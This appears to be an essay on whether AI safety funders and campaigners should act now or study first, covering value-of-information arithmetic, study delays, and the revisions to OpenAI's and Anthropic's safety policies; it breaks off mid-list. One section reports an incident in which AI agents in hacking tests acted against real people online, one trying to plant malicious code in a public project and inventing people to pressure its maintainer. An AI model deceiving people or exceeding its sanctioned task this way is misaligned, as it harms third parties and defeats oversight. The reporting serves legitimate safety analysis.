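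Few actions on AI have passed a test like this. When Brundage published his list of things worth doing on any timeline, commenters disputed much of it. One thought that serious regulation was plausibly a bad idea and that placing well-intentioned people in AI companies had probably done more harm than good so far. Another warned that regulations tend to end up serving special interests. Brundage conceded that the actions were worth doing on any timeline according to his own model, and that he should have distinguished them from actions all reasonable observers would support.

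People who already took AI risk seriously disagreed about some of the most ordinary proposals in the field. If they can't agree that regulation has a positive effect, a campaigner should hesitate to call a particular law robustly good. A study is also worth more when the action being considered might do harm.

### Waiting is also a choice

Advocates reasonably reply that nobody has shown waiting to be safe either. While researchers study the options, companies train more capable models and lobby against regulation, and legislators form opinions based on what their visitors tell them. The foundation's tables give doing nothing a value of 0, but its true value could be strongly negative.

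*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses this reply against Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but expects a bias towards action to lock in bad rules. The post argues that if the risk of takeover is about 50%, inaction is far more dangerous than bad rules. It also points out that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed, so waiting would not avoid either problem. It attributes most of the disagreement to Ball's much lower estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept this argument and still prefer to wait.

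The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before action, but a poor argument against research. If nobody knows whether acting or waiting is better, the two may look about equally good, which is when an answer is most valuable. Someone persuaded by the reply should start the campaign now and also fund studies that could show it is a mistake. The CeSIA post accepts this. Its author would like to fund research that disproves it, and mentions that the post might be wrong if a takeover by humans using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI itself.

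## The case for quick studies of high-stakes questions

A foundation that starts the campaign today can still spend a little on checking whether it chose well. Suppose it is about to put $10 million into programme A, and a researcher offers to find out for $10,000 whether legislators are willing to act. If the study only confirmed the plan, the campaign would lose a thousandth of its money, and the foundation would lose about 0.06 of the 60 it expects. If the study correctly showed that the foundation was in world Y, the result would rise from 0 to 80, a gain more than 1,300 times as large as that loss.

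A study is worth doing, roughly, if its share of the budget is smaller than the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the resulting improvement. The next table gives the lowest chance of changing the decision at which a study breaks even.

| Improvement when the decision changes | Study costs 0.1% of the budget | Study costs 1% | Study costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | never pays |
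| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |

To break even, a study that takes a tenth of the budget needs a good chance of changing something important. One that takes a thousandth breaks even if 99 such studies in a hundred just confirm the plan and the other makes the programme 10% better.

The table assumes that the changes are improvements, but quick studies are often wrong, and their main danger is that people believe them too readily. If the foundation paid for a study that picks the right world 60 per cent of the time, and did whatever it recommended, its expected result would fall from 60 to about 55. That loss is about eighty times what the study cost. Following a study blindly beats ignoring it only if the study is right more than about 65 per cent of the time.

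### Three tests

The argument covers studies that are cheap, fast and tied to a named decision.

A $10,000 study is cheap if it informs a $10 million grant but far too expensive if it informs a $50,000 one. The comparison should also include what the researcher would otherwise have done. If the only person who can do the study is also the only person who can run the campaign, the study takes away several weeks of campaigning.

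A quick study finishes while the people deciding still have time to act on it, and that time may run out long before the decision itself. If a vote is three years away and programmes need two and a half years to run before it, they must start within six months, so a three-month study would arrive in time but a one-year study would not.

To tie a study to a decision, someone writes down beforehand who will decide, when, what they will do if they learn nothing new, and which finding would make them do something else. If nobody can describe such a finding, q (the chance that the answer changes the decision) is close to zero, and the study isn't worth doing, however little time or money it takes.

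A study that passes all three might take three months, cost a thousandth of the budget and be right four times in five. Suppose the campaign continues during the study and the median time to the decision point is three years. A perfectly timed answer would be worth 13.6, and the risk of being late reduces this to 12.8. If there is an even chance that events would have supplied the answer anyway, 6.4 remains. The study costs 0.06, so it breaks even if the foundation acts on about one unwelcome finding in a hundred. If it acts on half of them, the study returns more than fifty times its cost.

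One weakness of this argument is that it justifies almost any cheap study. A hundred studies, each costing a thousandth of the budget, would use a tenth of it, and many would answer overlapping questions. People are also bad at distinguishing a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, and the argument depends on that difference. Asking which decision a study could change, and what finding would change it, is a better safeguard than asking for a probability.

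### Decisions that depend on dates

Campaigners often say that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive fail this third test. When Elmore argued this in April 2025, tlevin replied with a list of choices that depend on when the most important decisions will come.

- Anyone planning a political strategy, including PauseAI, needs to know how many of those decisions the current US administration will make.
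- Public communication is worth more if the people making the decisions will still remember what they heard in 2025.
- Someone considering graduate school has to weigh the skills gained against the years out of action.
- Philanthropists have more reason to hold money back if the key decisions are far away.
- Technical safety research on today's models is worth more if the most transformative models turn out to resemble them.

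Another commenter, OscarD, said that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one American party has more reason to choose the Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029, when the present term ends. He gave the Democrats about a 50 per cent chance of holding the presidency after that.

On those assumptions alone, the Republicans are the better choice whenever the important decisions come, since they hold the presidency now and have an even chance of holding it later. The timing matters only to someone with a reason to prefer the Democrats. If an adviser's contacts make her 50 per cent more effective with Democrats, for example, she should choose the Republicans only if more than 20 per cent of the important decisions will come before 2029. Greenblatt's rough distribution put 15 per cent before 2029, and tlevin's weights for leverage raised this to 44 per cent. Testing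 those weights for a few days could therefore change her choice of career, but a forecast precise to the month would not help her.

Other choices don't depend on the date in this way. David Manheim wrote under the same post that if the world faces 90 per cent unemployment, it needs the same policies whether that is five years away or seven, though he allowed that the politics would differ. So the date may affect whom to persuade much more than which policies to propose.

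Elmore replied that she objected mainly to using timelines to choose interventions, not careers. Benjamin Todd, who writes career advice, thought that the large shift in expectations between 2022 and 2024 should have made many people reconsider their plans, but that nobody should adjust them month by month. That advice fits occasional quick studies after big changes better than continuous forecasting.

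Matrice Jacobine relayed a complaint that AGI forecasts depend mostly on a few assumptions, such as whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, and that refining the other estimates hardly changes the result. If that is right, a three-month study should focus on one of those assumptions.

### What a better date is worth to a funder

To study when philanthropists should spend, Cook adapted a detailed model from Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). A single funder divides money between research and influence over how people develop AI. Unspent money grows, extra spending brings diminishing returns, and other people compete for influence. The medium-difficulty version assumes that AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of going well if it arrived immediately. The model calculates the yearly spending that gives the best chance of success, counting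 later successes for less.

Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each of his two median dates, 2027 and 2039 (the later one from the prediction site Metaculus), then scored both schedules under both views of the date.

| | Spending planned for 2027 | Spending planned for 2039 | Gain from the right plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early view is right | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| Late view is right | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

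Someone who wrongly expects AI soon loses more than someone who wrongly expects it late, probably because money spent early can't grow. In a second version, where a community divides its effort between building capacity and using it, the gains were 18 and 45 per cent.

The post's summary gives a 40 per cent gain for moving from near certainty in the late date to near certainty in the early one, and 20 per cent for the reverse. It has probably swapped the two labels, because the detailed results and Cook's conclusions both show the larger gain for people who were wrongly confident of an early date.

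Either way, these are gains from correcting an extreme mistake. Cook found very little benefit in moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in one of the views, because a funder can adjust a spending rate gradually and a small error near the best rate loses almost nothing. If the loss grows with the square of the error, a ten-point mistake loses about a hundredth as much as a complete one, or 0.2 to 0.35 per cent. A study costing a thousandth of the budget might just be worthwhile if it corrected that mistake. The foundation's choice between A and B is different, because it should keep its money where it is until its confidence in world X falls from 60 per cent to below 44, and then move all of it.

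The answer might also have left the next step unchanged. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year on AI risk, whereas the recommended rate in their model was at least 5 per cent and in some cases 35. Cook pointed out that spending was too low even for someone who expected the later date. A better forecast would therefore have changed only how much more to spend.

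The choice of model may matter more than the assumed date of AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* uses a simpler calculation, in which the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year, even with an early date for AGI, though its author says the model is wrong. Cook expected lower gains from a more robust version of his model. In 2022, a short study of how quickly extra spending stops helping could have been worth more to a funder than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

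### How long studies take

In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published findings on a security incident one week after discovering it. In July it had been comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents try to solve hacking challenges, testing seven models in 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed suspicious traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) gives the publication date as 4 August.

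AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

A week was enough to show that this could happen, but not how often it would. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a badly configured task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The counts imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, but this isn't a reliable rate because the runs weren't independent. Some agents reused accounts and instructions left by earlier agents. Few planned studies could match AISI's speed, because it already had the models, software and staff in place and was reporting an accident instead of answering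 a question it had set itself. The report was still quick enough for AISI's next decision, which was to stop allowing internet access by default in such tests.

A study takes longer when people have to learn something. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks.

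Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

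The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and left the question partly open. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The most useful result for a policymaker is probably the upper limit of 2.6, which makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models unlikely. Hong and colleagues warn against treating this limit as a worst case for later systems. The chatbots often failed by giving wrong genetic sequences, and the researchers report that newer biology models make far fewer mistakes of that kind.

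Surveys need no laboratory, but one of the best known was slow to appear. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected answers in December 2024 and had published the results by September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the 1,580 respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The equivalent date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

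These forecasts date from December 2024. If the main forecast had kept moving at the same pace as between the last two surveys, it would have reached about 2035 by publication, though nobody knows whether it did. Prompt publication would still have left other problems. The forecast for when machines could take over all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 forecast for a question that sounds nearly the same. Only 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

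The method did not require the delay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents in a preprint on 5 January 2024, less than three months after they had answered. In July 2025, when AlexChalk asked for newer results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they were still news more than a year later. Publishing the headline figures first and the full analysis afterwards would probably have avoided most of the wait.

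Other expert studies fall in between. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that MIT researchers questioned 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. At the quick end, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey by the news site Cybernews, in which 22 per cent of 103 researchers said AGI already exists.

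| Study | Gathered evidence | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, 122 runs | July 2026 | August 2026 | 1 week |
| News site's survey, 103 researchers | October 2026 | by early November 2026 | a month or less |
| Survey of 2,778 researchers | late 2023 | January 2024 | under 3 months |
| Biology trial, 153 beginners | June–August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Interviews with 25 researchers | August–September 2025 | March 2026 | about 6 months |
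| Three-round panel of 272 experts | late 2025 | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Survey of 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | by September 2026 | up to 21 months |

If findings about AI lose half their relevance every year, a study that appears after six months has lost about 30 per cent, and one that appears after 21 months has lost about 70. The small survey is faster but less precise. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points, which is precise enough to show that expert opinion is divided, but not to detect a slight shift since the previous year.

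### Tests that models outgrow

Some findings expire because the models improve beyond what the test can measure. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR could only say that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because its tasks don't give reliable results beyond that.

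Scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, also rose quickly. When Epoch released Tier 4, its hardest group of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Between the two tests, Epoch had corrected faulty problems and reduced the number from 50 to 43, but that can explain little of the gap. A funder who relied on the launch scores to choose projects in 2026 would have badly underestimated the models.

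Harder tests stay useful for less time than one might expect. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that a stricter version of METR's horizon doubles in a little over four months. At four months per doubling, a test with tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage would last one year. A test meant to last three years would need tasks about 500 times as long. Starting from 16 hours, each task would take one person about four years, and somebody would have to measure how long people take to complete them.

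### Findings that last

Results showing that a model can do something usually last longer than results showing that it can't. Once an agent has invented people to deceive a software maintainer, everyone knows that such deception is possible, and later models will probably be at least as capable of it. The observation is weaker evidence of how often future models will do it, because developers may train them not to. The biology trial failed to find a large effect, and that result becomes less informative with each new model.

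Part of the trial may keep its value, however. The 76 people without chatbots show how far beginners get with search engines and videos alone, which probably changes much more slowly than AI does. A later trial with newer models could compare its own internet-only group with this one and plan around the low success rate, which Hong and colleagues had to guess. Comparing the two trials would still require the same tasks and similar participants.

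Repeating a survey question also helps. A single forecast of 2042 goes out of date quickly, but the AI Impacts surveys show the forecast falling from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, with the largest drop between 2022 and 2023. A funder can use this history to judge how much to distrust the latest figure. The benefit depends on keeping the wording the same, because the answers to two similar questions differed by 56 years.

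Studies of institutions, such as those on which agencies can legally stop a company from releasing a product, probably stay accurate the longest. The foundation's $10,000 study of whether legislators are willing to act is more likely to go out of date, since an election or a frightening accident could overturn its findings, but a new benchmark score would not.

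## The case for acting now and revising by rule

The foundation could start the campaign now, pick a sign to watch for, and write down what it will do if the sign appears, rather than rely on one study that may soon go out of date. For example, it might promise to move its money to the safety tools if no committee has held a hearing on the bill within eighteen months.

How good this rule is depends on how different worlds X and Y will look by then. Suppose a hearing has an 80 per cent chance of happening in world X, where legislators are willing to act, and a 20 per cent chance in world Y. Eighteen months without a hearing would lower the probability of X from 60 per cent to about 27. The tools are the better programme whenever that probability is below 44 per cent, so the foundation should switch to them. Leaving aside the lost months, the rule is worth 13.6, the same as a study that is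 right four times in five. But if the chances of a hearing were 60 and 40 per cent, eighteen months without one would lower the probability of X only to 50 per cent. The rule would still make the foundation switch, even though 50 per cent is above the threshold.

People who favour this kind of adaptive strategy argue that research and action need not compete. Action starts at once, and evidence is still useful because somebody has already decided what it will change. Writing the rule early is meant to raise q, the chance that an answer changes the decision. If a rule raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, the one-year study in the earlier model would be worth about 11 instead of 6. AI companies have published rules of this kind since 2023, so there is now some evidence on whether companies follow them.

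### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can change a technology easily while it is young, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can see it, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

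Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast well enough to escape the dilemma. He advised choosing options that let people discover mistakes early and correct them easily, even if another option looked somewhat better. For the foundation, that would favour one-year grants over a ten-year endowment. A legislature could put a review date in its law.

AI changes so fast that forecasting is especially hard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first safety policy in September 2023. Two and a half years later, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks.

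### What an open choice is worth

In 1974, six years before Collingridge's book, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to calculate the value of keeping options open. They were studying whether to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards, and they called this value quasi-option value. Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, faces a similar choice, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publishing brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 0.6 probability that the model proves harmless and brings a further benefit of 50, and a 0.4 probability that criminals find a serious use for it, causing a loss of 60. The expected later result is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6, so publishing today is worth 16 and never publishing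 is worth 0.

Now suppose the company could learn which case is true by spending a year watching people use the model through its website. If it waits, it gives up the 10 but publishes only if the model is harmless, for an expected result of 0.6 × 50 = 30. If it waited and learned nothing, it would publish anyway, for an expected result of 6. The difference, 24, is the quasi-option value. It is more than the 10 the company gives up, so the company should wait.

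A company that considered only the average of 6 would have published at once. Henry argued more generally that people who replace an uncertain future with its average take irreversible steps too often. The result depends on learning something during the delay. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of finding out within the year is above about 42 per cent.

Quasi-option value is a reason to take whichever course leaves more choices open, and doing nothing often closes some of them. A government that requires companies to report AI accidents can repeal the requirement later, but one that collects no reports in 2027 can't go back in 2030 and collect them.

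Climate economists faced the same complication. In the early 1990s Alan Manne and Richard Richels studied "act, then learn" decisions, in which countries choose how far to cut emissions over the next few decades before they know how bad climate change will be, and adjust once they do. The best first step is usually a hedge, a larger cut than would suit a mild problem and a smaller one than would suit a severe problem. Cutting too little and cutting too much are both hard to undo, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and closing a power station too early wastes money. So there is a mathematical case for a first step that is easy to adjust, but it doesn't by itself determine the step's size.

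### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies similar reasoning to AI. Its 2025 and 2026 editions describe an evidence dilemma, which arises because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes.

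The 2025 edition mentions two ways to soften the dilemma. One is to agree on measures that take effect when particular evidence of risk appears. The other is to make developers provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. If the evidence is ambiguous, the developer may carry on under the first arrangement but has to stop under the second.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can make the dilemma worse. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. Harms that are easy to measure, or that have happened before, get more study than new or diffuse ones. The paper compares today's calls for evidence with the calls for more research that the tobacco industry made around 1965, and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, to delay regulation. The comparison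 shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that everyone making it today has that motive.

Their remedy is to start with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025) put more weight on evidence as the basis for policy, but they too want governments to use policy to generate it. They propose encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

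Rules like these also suit the foundation. It could campaign for a reporting duty first and for limits on training later. The reports would help show whether the limits were needed. Rules written too early can do harm, but a reporting duty that proved pointless or harmful would probably be one of the easier ones to repeal.

### One commitment, part by part

The rules that AI companies have written for themselves are mostly if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes these as promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. That December, Karnofsky (2024) added that the developer will delay deployment if necessary, which is the expensive part of the commitment.

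People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Elmore complained of plans that change with every new forecast, but an if-then commitment need not change until tests show a sign of the capability. If that sign never appears, the developer has spent little beyond the cost of testing.

OpenAI's rule on hacking is worth examining because the company has had to use it. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. For hacking, the level depends on how well a model can attack computer systems without a person's help.

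A model crosses the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involvement. It also crosses the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected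 operating system.

That is strong evidence of skill, but one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so somebody had to judge whether the results would carry over. OpenAI made that judgment early and cautiously. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it strengthened its protections before it confirmed the finding on 1 September.

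Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the burden of protection is small compared with the harm. If safeguards would avert a harm ten times as large as the burden they impose, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent. If the burden is half as large as the harm, as it might be for an indefinite halt, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. A company that uses the same vague sign to trigger both a filter and a halt will therefore be much more tempted to dispute the sign when it triggers the halt.

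OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, and it delayed parts of Astra's development while it built them. In tests with tricks designed to extract forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also uses automatic filters, monitors the model's reasoning and actions, and planned to give a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities first.

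The weakest part is that OpenAI itself decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It used outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but named nobody outside the company with the power to stop the release. The rule held to the extent that OpenAI declared the result, accepted a delay and restricted access, but the claim that the safeguards were sufficient rests mainly on its own word.

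OpenAI has since proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The proposal moves OpenAI towards the second of the two arrangements in the International AI Safety Report, because a developer that can't make the argument would have to stop even if no test has clearly shown a danger.

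### What happened to Anthropic's policy

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind and that eleven others have followed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally paired levels of dangerous ability with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had the protections to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if it lacked them.

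Anthropic followed its rule on biological and chemical weapons. It switched on its third level of protection in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that its newest model was below the threshold. By then it had developed filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build them. It found the cost reasonable and still maintains the protections.

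Other parts worked less well. Anthropic expected the thresholds to mark clear moments when it could persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high. The trial with 153 beginners did not resolve the question, partly because stronger models were out by the time it finished.

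Anthropic (2026) also reported a smaller lapse in a review of its first year under the policy: it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The first policy had called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a model six times further along in scaling reached the threshold. Anthropic found that it could not predict that margin with confidence using its methods.

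The margin matters because protections take time to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates normal progress with a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At that pace, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If AI doubled the speed of progress, the margin would last about five. A protection that takes a year to build would come too late in either case, even if the test were perfect.

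Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. It argued mainly that the risk depends on every developer, and that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but the strongest security measures, meant to protect model weights from hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

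The pledge had never been unconditional in practice. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to weaken its protections if a competitor reached a threshold without similar ones. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they were less worried than others when the pledge disappeared, but they think a company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a costly and therefore convincing signal, while a published report of high risk would attract much less attention.

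### When the threshold moves

Critics object that companies rewrite thresholds as they approach them. The strongest example is Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that do AI research.

| Version of the policy | The sign | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | A model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
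| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue the relevant goals in its own public roadmap |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test models' behaviour, and publish reports for outside review |

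The earlier policy had two thresholds, and the doubling of progress was the higher one. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later the company removed the lower threshold, which it was about to reach, and kept the higher one.

Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for stronger models, so it did part of what the lower threshold would have required. But the episode is close to what a sceptic would have predicted. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, lists the change among his complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses those complaints and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including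 strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to one of its models.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a broader version of the complaint. Its author imagines the triggers people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that behaves deceptively or breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. Signs like these have since appeared and development has not halted, so the author thinks developers should now do whatever they would have promised then. Triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, so this doesn't show what anyone would have committed to in 2020. But the example does show how a sign can lose its force when it arrives gradually, in mild forms that people get used to.

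The main reply comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the policy always allowed for revision and had expressly warned that key commitments might be dropped if competitors did not match them. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that a heavy penalty gives a company a reason to deny crossing the line. If crossing a threshold triggers a pause, the people who interpret the tests will be under pressure to find that the model falls just short.

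Events later in 2026 give this reply some support. METR, which measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks studying how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A threshold set at double the earlier pace falls inside that range, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

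In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it did so in a filing for its sale of shares, based on the models it expected to build. According to a document published the day before, Anthropic's newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

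A company intent on avoiding its own rule could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait. Anthropic didn't wait, which fits the argument that people report a sign more honestly when the penalty is modest. But outside reviewers were already questioning its position, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be candid. One declaration isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

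At least one of the measures was ready before the sign appeared. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates its completion to 6 October, almost three months early and a month before the declaration. The roadmap isn't binding, so here a soft target did better than the binding-sounding pledge it partly replaced, though it was also much easier to keep.

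The record suggests that companies follow their rules when the required measure is manageable and competitors are likely to do something similar, and revise them when the measure would put them behind. Some revisions are reasonable. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic clarified that its doubling referred to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity, which it couldn't have done if the rule were fixed. Revisions deserve distrust when they weaken a measure shortly before the warning sign that triggers it is expected, especially if the company that benefits also makes the decision. Companies would be much less tempted to make such changes if an outsider had to consent to them, or if they took effect only after the next model.

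Laws could do this more firmly than promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that would let regulators hold back models. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to let approved outsiders test their models, and the authorities could block training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. After a large jump in capability, a developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version of this wait.

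The waiting period would give researchers time to produce some of the evidence that the other rules need, but not much. AISI's one-week incident report would fit into 14 days. METR's eleven-week study would fit into 90 days but not 60. The biology trial took far too long for even 90 days. Amodei would let the regulator extend the wait, and it would probably have to do so whenever a question needed a trial like that one.

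## The case for leaving later questions to AI-assisted researchers

A 90-day wait is too short for most studies people do now, but it might be long enough if AI systems did most of the research. People who favour punting plan around that possibility and would work now only on the questions that can't wait for such help.

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob, makes the case for leaving later questions in AI strategy to AI-assisted researchers. AI strategy is the study of which risks, policies and plans matter most as AI advances. Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted it in February. The argument has four steps.

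1. AI strategy has more open questions than people have time to answer.
2. At some point AI systems, together with the larger number of people who will be paying attention by then, will provide far more capacity for answering them.
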